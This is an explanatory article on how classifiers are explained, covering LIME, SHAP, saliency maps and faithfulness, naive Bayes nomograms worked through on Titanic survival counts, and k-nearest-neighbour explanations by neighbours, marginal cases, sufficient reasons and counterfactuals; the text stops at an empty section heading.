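# How LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and model visualisations explain a classifier

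## What a classifier is and what it means to explain its mechanism

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to a class. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a medical classifier may sort scans into cancerous and healthy. The description consists of features, which are input variables such as a word in a message, a pixel in an image or the sex of a passenger on a ship. Classifiers usually compute a probability for each class, then pick the most probable class.

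Explaining a classifier means showing a person how the features of a case lead to the output. LIME does this by fitting a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP does it by dividing a prediction among the features. A saliency map marks the pixels or regions of an image that matter most to the output. Some simple classifiers don't need these methods, because a drawing of the model shows how it works.

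Take an invented spam filter that checks a message for two words, "free" and "winner", and returns a probability of spam:

| | "winner" absent | "winner" present |
|---|---|---|
| "free" absent | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "free" present | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A decision boundary separates inputs that receive one class from those that receive another. With two classes, it lies where the probability equals 0.5, so here it separates one cell of the table from the other three, and only a message with both words is classified as spam. Where features vary continuously, as age and fare do, the boundary is a line or a surface. For a linear classifier with two features, it is the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) count linear classifiers as interpretable because the class of a case depends on which side of that boundary it lies on.

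The predicted class doesn't show everything the function computes. If adding the word "winner" to a message raises its spam probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the classifier still labels it legitimate. Explanation methods therefore mostly work with the probability, or with the score it is computed from.

The filter needs no special method to explain it, since four numbers are the whole function. But with thirty yes-or-no features, the table would need more than a billion entries. A neural network avoids the table by passing the input through layers that multiply it by learned numbers (its weights) and apply non-linear transformations. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, concludes that no human can follow the exact path from input to output, which is why such a model is called a "black box". Doran and colleagues call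 a system "opaque" if its owner keeps its workings secret, or if anyone may inspect it but doing so gives no insight. Large neural networks are opaque in the second sense even when every weight is public.

Doran and colleagues also point out that an opaque system can still output words or pictures along with its answer, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient without explaining how the laboratory tests work. The user then has to work out how they support the answer, and two users may reason differently.

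### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is built in when the designer restricts the model to a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few coefficients. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) places LIME, SHAP and saliency maps in this second group.

The line between interpretable models and post-hoc methods is not sharp. *Methods Overview* calls only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable" and treats many others as interpretable only in part, or only one prediction at a time. Its example of the last kind is a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) image classifier, which finds the k most similar stored images and returns their most common class. Showing those k images fully explains the prediction, even if nobody could look through the entire collection.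 In a linear regression, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and subtracting the feature's average effect gives Shapley values, which SHAP computes and textbooks usually class as post-hoc.

Post-hoc methods differ in the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. It samples cases, alters them, collects the model's new outputs and summarises the changes. LIME works like this, and so does SHAP in its general form. A model-specific method reads internal parts of a particular kind of model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that saliency maps can be of either type. One early technique, Occlusion, covers patches of an image with grey squares and measures how the prediction changes. Others compute the gradient, i.e. how fast the output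 changes as each pixel changes, which in practice requires access to the network.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a dataset. In the spam filter, the word "free" adds 0.2 to the probability if "winner" is absent and 0.5 if it is present. Suppose half of all messages contain "winner", whether or not they also contain "free". A global summary would then give "free" an average effect of 0.35, which is not its effect in any message.

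LIME and SHAP express their local explanations as attributions. An attribution is a number given to a feature for its part in one prediction, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the task as splitting a single prediction into such contributions. In the additive form the contributions sum to the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the output when the method treats every feature as absent, and φᵢ is the share of feature i. For a message with both words, φ₀ is 0.1 and the remaining 0.8 is divided between the two words. Deleting each word in turn does not determine the shares, because deleting "free" lowers the output by 0.5 and deleting "winner" lowers it by 0.6, for a total of 1.1. The total exceeds 0.8 because the words reinforce each other, and any additive method needs a rule for dividing that joint effect.

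An explanation method that removes features must also define "absent". A word can be deleted from a message, but a classifier that expects a number for a passenger's age must receive one. The values that replace absent features are called the baseline, or the background data if they come from a sample of cases. For images, *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) describes a version of LIME in which an absent pixel takes a background colour such as white. If the background is white, removing a pixel that was already white changes nothing, so that pixel can receive no real weight, however much the classifier relies on white space.

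An attribution is also easy to mistake for a causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. For example, a model might use sex, age, fare and ticket class to predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. Moving a passenger from third class to first would also have changed the fare, but the attribution for ticket class alone may not include the effect of that change.

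Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses the common definition, that a faithful explanation accurately represents the true reasoning process behind a prediction. The paper also cites researchers in the field who acknowledge that this description is loose and that there is no agreed formal definition.

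Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and from correctness about the subject matter. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a correct argument for an answer is unfaithful if the model reached the answer another way. Conversely, an explanation can be faithful when the model relies on bad evidence. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) mentions saliency maps for cancer images that may highlight the name of the hospital. A radiologist would not accept the name as evidence of cancer, but if the classifier relies on it, the map is faithful and the fault lies in the classifier.

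How to judge faithfulness is less settled, partly because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to work with proxies (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations language models give of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. It compares this behavioural standard to LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model to predict the complex model's outputs on nearby inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* had earlier objected that tests confined to a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the explanation matches the model's decision process. Both standards are useful, but an explanation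 can help predict a model's outputs without matching the process that produced them.

### Two senses of "mechanistic"

In a broad sense, a mechanistic explanation cites the process that led to an outcome. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, give the example "the car stopped because it ran out of gas". This explanation names an earlier condition and relies on a stable principle, so the car would stop again under the same conditions. A teleological explanation instead cites a purpose, such as "the car stopped to let pedestrians cross". "The car stopped because it ground to a halt" only restates the event.

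The broad sense also excludes reasons that would justify an output but did not produce it. For example, the practice of putting women and children into the lifeboats first is a good reason to expect that a woman on the Titanic survived. But the model returns a high probability for her because of the entry "female" and the numbers learned from the passenger list.

People may prefer explanations that give a purpose to ones that describe a process. In a study by Gyevnar and colleagues, 382 participants judged explanations of driving decisions. They rated teleological explanations, which cite a purpose, well above counterfactual ones, which state how things could have gone differently. How purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its rated quality. According to the same paper, methods for explaining AI mostly give mechanistic explanations, because their designers aim to trace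 the chain from input to output. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are often called "mechanistic" in this sense.

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" in a narrower sense. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) does not require regularity, only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. In the broad sense, running out of fuel explains why a car stopped. A narrow explanation would describe how fuel burns in the cylinders, how the pistons drive the crankshaft, and why all of this stops without fuel.

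The encyclopedia gives the example of a balloon that expands when heated. The rise in temperature explains the expansion by giving its causal history. The faster motion of the molecules, which strike the skin with greater force, explains it by giving the internal structure of what happened. A law that relates temperature to volume does not describe this structure. Philosophers call a model "purely phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the relevant causal structure between them. A narrow explanation may leave out a great deal, but it must convey something about the mechanism's internal structure.

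Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, identifies candidate parts and activities in a neural network. An image classifier slides small filters across the picture to detect patterns, removes negative values, pools neighbouring outputs, repeats this over many layers and then converts raw scores into class probabilities. A narrow explanation would describe which of these parts do what for a given decision and how their arrangement produces the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes causal-mechanistic explanation in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, the research that reverse-engineers computations inside trained networks.

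Researchers disagree about whether LIME, SHAP and saliency maps ever explain a classifier's mechanism in the narrow sense. Smart and Kasirzadeh distinguish mechanistic interpretations from "non-mechanistic approximations" that relate input features to outputs. Rabiza argues that saliency methods do not give complete mechanistic explanations on their own but can help find the relevant parts.

### Three things an explanation might reveal

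Suppose the spam filter's probabilities come from forty past messages, ten for each combination of the two words, and that the four groups contained one, three, four and nine spam messages. Someone who asks why a new message with both words scored 0.9 may want to know how the output depends on the inputs. The table of four probabilities shows this completely. For example, removing "free" lowers the score to 0.4.

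The question may instead be which stored data or parameters produced the score. In this case, it was the ten old messages that contained both words, nine of them spam. We can measure each message's influence by leaving it out and recalculating. Removing one spam message would lower the score from 0.9 to 8/9, or about 0.89, while removing the only legitimate message would raise it to 1. The legitimate message therefore changes the score about nine times as much as any of the others. A k-NN classifier also uses its stored cases directly each time it makes a prediction. In a neural network, the training cases affect predictions only through the weights, so leaving one out means training the network again. Zhang and colleagues describe a range of approximations designed to avoid this retraining.

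The third thing is the series of internal steps. One program might look up the score in the table. Another might compute 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3ab, where a is 1 if the message contains "free", b is 1 if it contains "winner", and each is 0 otherwise. A third might count the matching old messages each time. All three return the same score for every possible message, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for all of them. Finding out which steps a program took requires looking inside it.

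Zhang and colleagues divide the field similarly, into methods that score input features, training data and internal components such as neurons. They argue that the same few techniques (altering something and measuring the effect, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) can produce all three kinds of score. The component scores measure how much a neuron contributed to an output, but they don't describe the sequence of steps that produced it.

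A classifier's design determines how much of its mechanism can be read directly from it. Gilpin and colleagues contrast a neural network that recognises faces, which provides only the equations at its individual nodes, with a naive Bayes classifier, which stores the probabilities that link each feature to each outcome.

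## Drawing a naive Bayes classifier as a sum of evidence

A naive Bayes classifier learns from past cases how common each feature value is within each class. It then combines these numbers as if the features were independent within a class. If p is the predicted probability of a class, its log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, the classifier adds one term for the starting odds and one for each feature. The sum is short enough to draw in full, so a single drawing can show the whole model.

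### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, use a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It has three features: status (first, second or third class, or crew), age (adult or child) and sex. Write S for "survived", D for "died" and x₁, x₂, x₃ for one person's values. Bayes' rule gives the probability of survival:

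P(S | x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(S) × P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | S) / P(x₁, x₂, x₃)

P(S) is the prior, the share of everyone aboard who survived. The next factor is the share of survivors who had exactly this combination of values, which is hard to estimate when a combination is rare. For example, the table in Simonoff (1997), *The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course*, has only one girl in first class. The naive assumption replaces this factor with a product of three simpler ones:

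P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | S) = P(x₁ | S) × P(x₂ | S) × P(x₃ | S)

In words, once we know that a person survived, learning her sex tells us nothing more about her class or age. The model assumes the same about those who died. Bayes' rule for D has the same denominator as the rule for S, so dividing one by the other removes it and leaves the odds of survival. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

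log-odds of survival = log [P(S) / P(D)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | S) / P(xᵢ | D)]

The lecture notes *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier* call this sum the "weight of evidence". A positive term counts towards survival and a negative term against it.

Applying Bayes' rule to a single feature gives a simpler way to calculate each term. The ratio P(xᵢ | S) / P(xᵢ | D) equals the odds of survival among people with that value, divided by the odds among everyone. Možina and colleagues call its logarithm the log odds ratio. (In logistic regression, an odds ratio usually compares two values of a feature with each other, not one value with the whole population.)

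### The Titanic model in numbers

The counts go back to the British Board of Trade inquiry of 1912. Dawson (1995) compiled them for teaching in *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited* and later warned that they are not entirely correct, since one child in first class did die. Of 2,201 people aboard, 711 survived and 1,490 died, so the prior odds of survival are 711/1490 = 0.48 and the prior log-odds are −0.74.

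| Value | Survived | Died | Log odds ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 203 | 122 | 1.25 | 72 |
| Second class | 118 | 167 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.35 | −20 |
| Crew | 212 | 673 | −0.42 | −24 |
| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.05 | −3 |
| Child | 57 | 52 | 0.83 | 48 |
| Male | 367 | 1,364 | −0.57 | −33 |
| Female | 344 | 126 | 1.74 | 100 |

In first class the odds of survival were 203/122 = 1.66. This is 3.49 times the odds for everyone aboard, and the natural logarithm of 3.49 is 1.25. For an adult woman in first class, the model adds the prior and three terms:

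−0.74 + 1.25 − 0.05 + 1.74 ≈ 2.21

(The total uses unrounded terms.) The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.21)), or about 0.90.

If no one with a particular attribute value had survived, the term for that value would be minus infinity and would outweigh all other evidence. Implementations can avoid this with an estimate such as the Laplace correction, which pulls each probability away from zero and one.

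### How a nomogram draws the sum

A nomogram is a diagram that lets a reader find the result of a formula without calculating it. According to Možina and colleagues, the French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented it in 1891. Lubsen and others later drew one for logistic regression so that physicians could read the probability of a heart attack from a sheet of paper. Cancer specialists now use many such charts.

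In the Titanic nomogram, each feature has a horizontal ruler with a mark for each of its values, positioned by log odds ratio. On the points scale along the top, the largest log odds ratio, 1.74 for "female", counts as 100. The reader looks up the points above each mark that applies, adds them, finds the total on a scale at the bottom and reads the probability beside it. A child in first class has 48 + 72 = 120 points, or a probability of about 80%.

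All the rulers share the same zero. A mark at zero would belong to a group that survived at exactly the overall rate. Marks to the right raise the probability and marks to the left lower it. A feature whose value is unknown contributes zero points, so if no values are known, the total is zero and the probability is the prior, 32.3%. This model can therefore leave a feature out without anyone having to choose a substitute value.

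The length of a ruler is the largest difference the feature can make. The ruler for sex is 2.32 log-odds units long, the one for status 1.66 and the one for age 0.88. Length does not measure how much a feature matters for a typical person. Age, for example, contributes only −0.05 for adults, who made up 95% of those aboard.

The probability scale at the bottom is uneven, so equal distances on a ruler can correspond to different changes in probability. Changing "adult" to "child" always adds 0.88 to the log-odds. For a male passenger in first class, this raises the model's probability from 47% to 68%, but for a female passenger it rises only from 90% to 96%.

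The drawing shows the prior and the eight terms, which are all that is needed to calculate the model's prediction for any of the 16 possible combinations of values. A reader can therefore reproduce each prediction by hand, apart from small errors in reading the scales. The drawing comes directly from the model's terms, without sampling its outputs or fitting a simpler model to them. The whole drawing is a global explanation, and the marks for one person give a local explanation of that person's prediction. A program could get the same answer by multiplying the probabilities instead of adding logarithms. SHAP values for this model would be the same terms measured from a different zero point.

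### Confidence intervals

A term estimated from few people is less reliable than one estimated from many. Možina and colleagues therefore draw a horizontal line through each mark to show a confidence interval. With N people in total, a share p of whom survived, and Nᵢ people who have the value, a share pᵢ of whom survived, the variance of a term is

1 / [Nᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)] − 1 / [N p (1 − p)]

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance to each side. The paper omits the derivation, but a likely reason for subtracting is that the people with the value are part of the whole population, so the two estimates tend to err in the same direction.

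The interval is 1.25 ± 0.21 for first class, 0.83 ± 0.37 for children, who numbered only 109, and −0.05 ± 0.02 for the 2,092 adults. The bottom scale also has an interval, which runs from 0.87 to 0.92 for a woman in first class. The software, a component of the data-mining program Orange, can also draw a bar at each mark to show how many cases have that value.

### Information gains, pies and bars

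Kononenko had earlier used the same model to explain decisions as a sum. In *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes* (1992), he writes the probability of a class as its prior multiplied by one factor for each feature. Each factor is the probability of the class given that feature's value, divided by the prior. The factor's base-2 logarithm is the "information gain" in bits. Being in first class raises the probability of survival from 32.3% to 62.5%, a gain of 0.95 bits. It lowers the probability of death from 67.7% to 37.5%, a gain of −0.85 bits.

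These gains need a separate sum for each class. For the adult woman in first class, converting the sums back gives 1.37 for survival and 0.15 for death. A probability can't exceed 1, so each result must be divided by their total, 1.52, which again gives a survival probability of 0.90. Možina and colleagues call this extra step the main disadvantage of an earlier chart that plotted information gains. Log-odds avoid this step because they compare the two classes from the start.

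The Evidence Visualizer, part of the commercial program MineSet, draws the model with pies and bars. The tool's patent, *Method, system, and computer program product for visualizing an evidence classifier*, by Becker, Kohavi and colleagues, describes one row per feature and one pie per value. To size the slices, the program takes the share of each class that has the value and scales these shares to add up to one. For example, 28.6% of survivors and 8.2% of the dead travelled first class, so the "survived" slice fills 78% of the first-class pie. The height of a pie shows how many records have the value.

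Height matters because a pie that strongly favours one class may be based on very little data. In one of the patent's examples, a model sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. White veils are almost equally common in both classes, while brown and orange veils strongly suggest that a mushroom is edible and yellow veils that it is poisonous. But nearly all the mushrooms have white veils, so the pies for the other colours are very flat.

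When the user selects a class, bars replace the pies. The height of each bar is −log(1 − s), where s is the size of the slice for that class. The user can switch to "evidence against", which changes the height to −log(s). Bar heights add up across features, as the terms of a nomogram do. For survival, first class has 1.50 of evidence for and 0.25 of evidence against. The difference of 1.25 is its position on the nomogram, so with two classes both tools display the same quantity.

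Kohavi (2000), in *Data Mining and Visualization*, shows the bars for a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 in the United States. The bars rise with education, but with age they rise up to a point and then fall. Naive Bayes can represent this pattern because each age range has its own term. Kohavi adds that readable models are useful in practice because a loan officer legally has to explain why an applicant was refused.

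*Picturing Bayesians Classifiers* (Di Nunzio and Sordoni, 2012) summarises Becker's list of requirements for drawing such a classifier. Users should be able to see the whole model, compare the evidence from every value of every feature, judge how reliable the numbers are and classify cases interactively. The drawing should also remain usable with many features. Možina and colleagues claim that nomograms meet all of these requirements and argue that positions on a line are easier to compare than pie slices or bar heights. They cite Edward Tufte's criticism that pie charts do not order numbers along a visual dimension, and Colin Ware's finding that people struggle to read absolute quantities from colour saturation, which the Evidence Visualizer uses to show confidence. A nomogram also works on paper or a small screen.

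These arguments are reasonable, but the paper reports no experiment in which people used both drawings. One of the Evidence Visualizer's inventors later worked on a flat version, which Hansen and Becker's *Two dimensional evidence visualizer* presents as easier to visualise.

The pies have an advantage when there are more than two classes, because one pie can show them all, while a nomogram shows one class against the rest. According to the documentation for Orange's *Nomogram*, the probabilities from these calculations may not add up to 1 unless the user chooses to normalise them.

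### Where the picture misleads

The nomogram represents the model accurately, but the model can still be wrong about who survived. Its independence assumption implies that women made up the same share of survivors in first class as in the crew, but the actual shares were 69% and 9%. The table below compares the model's probabilities with what happened to each group of adults, using the full table of counts that the R Project distributes with its statistical software. It also includes a logistic regression fitted to the same counts with the same three features.

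| Adults | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Actually survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-class women | 90% | 89% | 97% |
| Third-class women | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| Crew women | 63% | 77% | 87% |
| First-class men | 47% | 41% | 33% |
| Third-class men | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| Crew men | 14% | 23% | 22% |

Men and women in the crew were both more likely to survive than third-class passengers of the same sex. A reader could conclude the opposite from the ruler for status, where the mark for crew lies slightly to the left of the mark for third class. Simonoff explains that the crew's overall survival rate is low because more than 97% of them were men. Naive Bayes counts this twice for men in the crew, because it subtracts 0.42 for "crew", which mostly reflects the crew's sex, and then another 0.57 for "male". It also subtracts the 0.42 for a woman in the crew, largely because her colleagues were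 men.

The model also returns probabilities for people who did not exist. There were no children in the crew, but the nomogram gives a boy in the crew a 29% chance of survival. The Evidence Visualizer turns its result grey when the selected values are contradictory under the model, such as a petal width and a petal length that never occur together in its data on irises. That warning would not appear for the boy, because some crew members and some children survived, and others in each group died. Neither value therefore rules out either class, and the model does not store the fact that the two never occurred together.

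The confidence intervals don't reveal the problem either. The interval for a woman in first class ends at 0.92, but 97% of the adult women in first class survived (140 of 144). The intervals cover the uncertainty from estimating each term with limited data. They rely on the independence assumption, so more data would narrow them without correcting the error.

Violating the independence assumption does not always make naive Bayes much worse at predicting classes. Kononenko tested it on two sets of medical records and compared it with a program that learns decision trees. Naive Bayes was 70% accurate on thyroid disease, against 73% for the decision trees, and 67% accurate on rheumatology, against 61%. He suggests that the features human experts use tend to depend only weakly on one another because the experts have defined them well. But a classifier can pick the right class even when its probabilities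 are badly wrong, and someone reading a nomogram to learn each feature's effect needs the terms to be right.

Logistic regression also adds one term per feature on the log-odds scale, but it fits all the terms together, so it can compensate for features that overlap. With only one feature there is no overlap, so a regression on status alone in Bentley's *Logistic Models in R* gives the same gaps as the naive Bayes ruler, with first class 1.66 above the crew, second class 0.81 above and third class 0.07 above. Adding age and sex to the regression moves the crew from 0.07 below third class to 0.92 above it, while the gap between women and men is 2.42, close to the naive Bayes value of 2.32.

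Možina and colleagues compared the two models by shifting each naive Bayes ruler so that its leftmost mark stood at zero, as is usual in nomograms for logistic regression. The only noticeable difference they found was the crew. On a second data set, of votes in the US House of Representatives, three of the six rulers they drew differed considerably. They prefer the naive Bayes version for insight into the data, partly because its zero means "no evidence either way" and it accepts unknown values. The crew is a serious counterexample, since the naive Bayes ruler represents the data less accurately there.

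Logistic regression also assumes that a feature's effect is the same whatever the other features are. It gives third-class women a 57% chance of survival, although most of them died. Simonoff found that this additive model fits the counts poorly because the effect of class differed between men and women. He chose a model with class, sex and their interaction, and left out age because children were under 5% of those aboard. That model would still fit on a nomogram, as a single ruler with eight marks, one for each combination of status and sex.

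## Explaining a k-nearest-neighbour classifier by its neighbours and distances

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier keeps all its past cases, whereas naive Bayes reduces them to a few terms. To classify a new case, k-NN measures its distance from each past case and lets the k nearest vote on its class. An explanation can show the cases that voted, but there is no sum of evidence to draw, as there is for naive Bayes. It is harder to show which features mattered, because they affect the vote only through the distances.

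### The algorithm and its map

An invented classifier uses the units of alcohol a person drank and their weight to predict whether they are over the legal limit for driving. It has stored these two features and the breath-test results for five people. The new case is Frank, who drank 7 units and weighs 70 kg.

| Stored person | Units | Weight (kg) | Breath test | Distance from Frank, weight in tens of kg | Distance from Frank, weight in kg |
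|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 65 | under | 5.02 | 7.07 |
| Ben | 3 | 70 | under | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Carl | 5 | 90 | under | 2.83 | 20.10 |
| Dora | 6 | 80 | over | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Eve | 8 | 70 | over | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The distance is Euclidean, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Dora differs from Frank by 1 unit and 10 kg, so with weight in tens of kilograms her distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. For k = 3, the nearest cases are Eve, Dora and Carl, and Frank is classified as "over" by two votes to one. For k = 5, all five people vote, so the model predicts "under" for any new person.

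In the last column, a difference of 10 kg counts as much as ten units of alcohol. The three nearest cases become Eve, Ben and Ann, and the answer for k = 3 changes to "under". Practitioners usually put features on comparable scales first, but the scale they choose is still part of the model, and a list of neighbours does not show it. The rest of this example uses tens of kilograms.

The model's decision map has units on the horizontal axis and weight on the vertical axis, and the colour of each point shows the class the model would return there. For k = 1, the map has one cell for each stored person, containing the points closer to that person than to anyone else. The edge between two cells runs halfway between the two stored people, at right angles to the line joining them. The decision boundary consists of the edges between "over" and "under" cells. It lies at 5 units for a weight of 80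 kg, at 4.7 for 70 kg and at 5 for 60 kg. According to this map, a person of 60 kg can drink slightly more than one of 70 kg, which is physiologically wrong but follows from the model's five stored cases.

When k = 1, a single mislabelled case creates an island of the wrong class, because every point in its cell copies its label. For larger k, its label wins only where enough other neighbours share it, so small islands tend to disappear and the border becomes smoother. Genuine small groups can disappear in the same way. In the example, moving from k = 1 to k = 3 shifts the border for a 70 kg person from 4.7 to 5.5 units. The border still consists of straight pieces, because Euclidean distance divides the space into regions with flat sides for every k, as Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) show in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*.

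The map is complete only because the model has two features. Suppose the model also used hours spent drinking, and Eve drank for nine hours and Frank for two. The distance between them would rise from 1 to √(1² + 7²) = 7.07, but a plot of units and weight would still show them side by side. Dropping a feature never increases a distance, so cases that look close on a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the model.

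The border also becomes unclear, because each point on the plane now stands for people with many different drinking times, some "over" and some "under", so it has no single colour. One remedy is to fix the drinking time and draw a slice, but the slice is correct only for that time. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so a two-dimensional slice would have to fix 782 of them.

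### What the neighbours show and leave out

A list of Frank's neighbours, with their distances and classes, shows the steps the program took. The program computed those distances, selected those three people and counted their votes. The explanation doesn't need a second model. A reader can also test the list by deleting cases. Deleting either Dora or Eve brings Ben into the vote and changes the answer to "under". If Carl is deleted, Ben replaces him and the answer stays the same.

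The list of neighbours doesn't show which features made these people near. A reader can work that out when there are two features, but not when there are hundreds. Barceló and colleagues therefore call the common view that k-NN is "self-interpretable" overly simplistic, because it assumes that people can understand the individual cases.

Splitting a distance by feature shows how a stored case differs from the new one, but it doesn't explain why that case is nearer than another. Eve's squared distance from Frank is 1 for units and 0 for weight. Ben also weighs 70 kg, so Eve is nearer to Frank than Ben is only because of her units. The class depends on comparisons like this between stored cases, which require more than one distance.

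### A case nearer the border

Frank might reply that Eve drank more than he did, so her result proves little about him. Dora is a better precedent because she was over the limit even though she drank less than Frank and weighs more. For this reason, Cummins and Bridge (2006) argue in *KLEOR* that the most convincing case lies between the new case and the decision boundary, unless some stored case is identical to the new one.

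Cummins and Bridge report an experiment by Doyle and colleagues in which an expert preferred a marginal case to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. In the one exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. But Doyle's method needs an expert to specify, for every feature and class, how useful a difference would be in an explanation. Cummins and Bridge wanted to find marginal cases using only the similarity measure that the classifier already has.

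Their simplest variant, Sim-Miss, finds the case of the other class nearest to the new case, then returns the case of the predicted class most similar to that one. For Frank, the nearest case of the other class is Carl, and the "over" person closest to Carl is Dora. A second variant, Global-Sim, also requires the new case to be closer to the returned case than to the case of the other class. The third, Attr-Sim, looks for a case with as many feature values as possible between those of the new case and the case of the other class. Both would also choose Dora, whose 6 units lie between 5 and 7 and whose 80 kg lie between 70 and 90.

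Cummins and Bridge tested the variants on data from 127 people they had breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students from their department each saw six pairs of explanations for correct predictions and chose the more convincing one in each pair. They preferred Sim-Miss to Doyle's method by 27 to 2, Attr-Sim by 22 to 6 and Global-Sim by 21 to 6. Sixteen of the thirty had already heard about marginal cases, but Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, found no major difference between them and the others. The comparison excluded the times when a variant found no suitable case and used the nearest one of the same class instead, which happened for 20% to 41% of new cases.

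The experiment was designed to measure how convincing the explanations were. Cummins and Bridge distinguish transparency, which is explaining how a system found its answer, from justification, which is convincing a user that the answer is right, and they aim for justification. A marginal case may have played no part in the prediction. With k = 1, for example, Eve alone determines Frank's class, and Dora has no effect on it.

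The argument from Dora to Frank also relies on knowing that alcohol raises the reading and body weight lowers it. The k-NN model has no such rule, as its border between 60 and 70 kg shows. A user may not know this either, and Cunningham and Nugent (2009) warn in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that the relevance of the chosen case may then be unclear. They examine a method that fits a small logistic regression around the new case to show how each difference in a feature affects the prediction.

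### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Barceló and colleagues explain a k-NN prediction through its features in two ways. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is an input with a different class, preferably as close as possible to the original.

For k = 3, Frank's 7 units are a sufficient reason for "over", because Dora and Eve stay among his three nearest neighbours whatever he weighs. His weight is not a sufficient reason, because a 70 kg person who drank 2 units would be classified as "under". Frank's nearest counterfactual is a person of the same weight who drank just under 5.5 units, for whom Ben replaces Eve among the three nearest.

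However, the formal definition of a sufficient reason covers every possible number, including a weight of −10 kg, at which the model would output "under" even for 7 units. Anyone using these explanations in practice therefore has to restrict the features to realistic values.

A sufficient reason is "minimal" if no feature can be dropped from it, and "minimum" if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with a k = 1 model that stores all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features. A combination is positive if it has the third feature and at least one of the other two. For a case with none of the features, the absence of the third guarantees a negative answer, and so does the absence of both the first and second. Both reasons are minimal, but only the one with a single feature is minimum. The nearest counterfactual for this case changes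 two features.

In a more realistic example, a model with k = 1 classifies images of handwritten fours and nines. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in one image of a four makes the model classify it as a nine. Those 13 pixels mark key differences between the two shapes and are easier to take in than a comparison of two whole images.

Some distance measures make such explanations harder to compute than others. In the table, "efficient" means that there is a known method whose computing time, for a fixed k, grows no faster than a power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that researchers know of no such method and have strong reasons to doubt that one exists.

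| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Checking a sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | efficient | efficient | efficient | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences | hard | efficient | hard | hard |
| Number of yes-or-no features that differ | hard | efficient | hard | hard |

Finding the closest point that belongs to the other class is easier with Euclidean distance, because the points equally far from two cases form a flat surface. A program can go through the flat-sided regions of the other class and find the closest point in each with standard optimisation methods. The number of regions grows quickly with k, so this search becomes slow for large k.

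With the other two distances and k = 1, a program can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by testing it against only the stored cases of the opposite class. For each of these cases, it keeps the features in the set as they are, copies all the others from the stored case, and classifies the result. The set is sufficient if the prediction never changes. To find a minimal sufficient reason, the program can start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest remain sufficient. The sufficient reason it finds may not be the smallest one.

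"Hard" refers to the worst case, and general-purpose solvers often do better. Barceló and colleagues expressed the search for counterfactuals as integer programs and as logical constraints, and ran both on a laptop with k = 1. They conclude that explanations are practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored cases, with running times under two minutes. The full set of digit images is much larger, with 60,000 training cases. They also did not test larger k, for which several of these problems are harder.

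### The vote as a layered network

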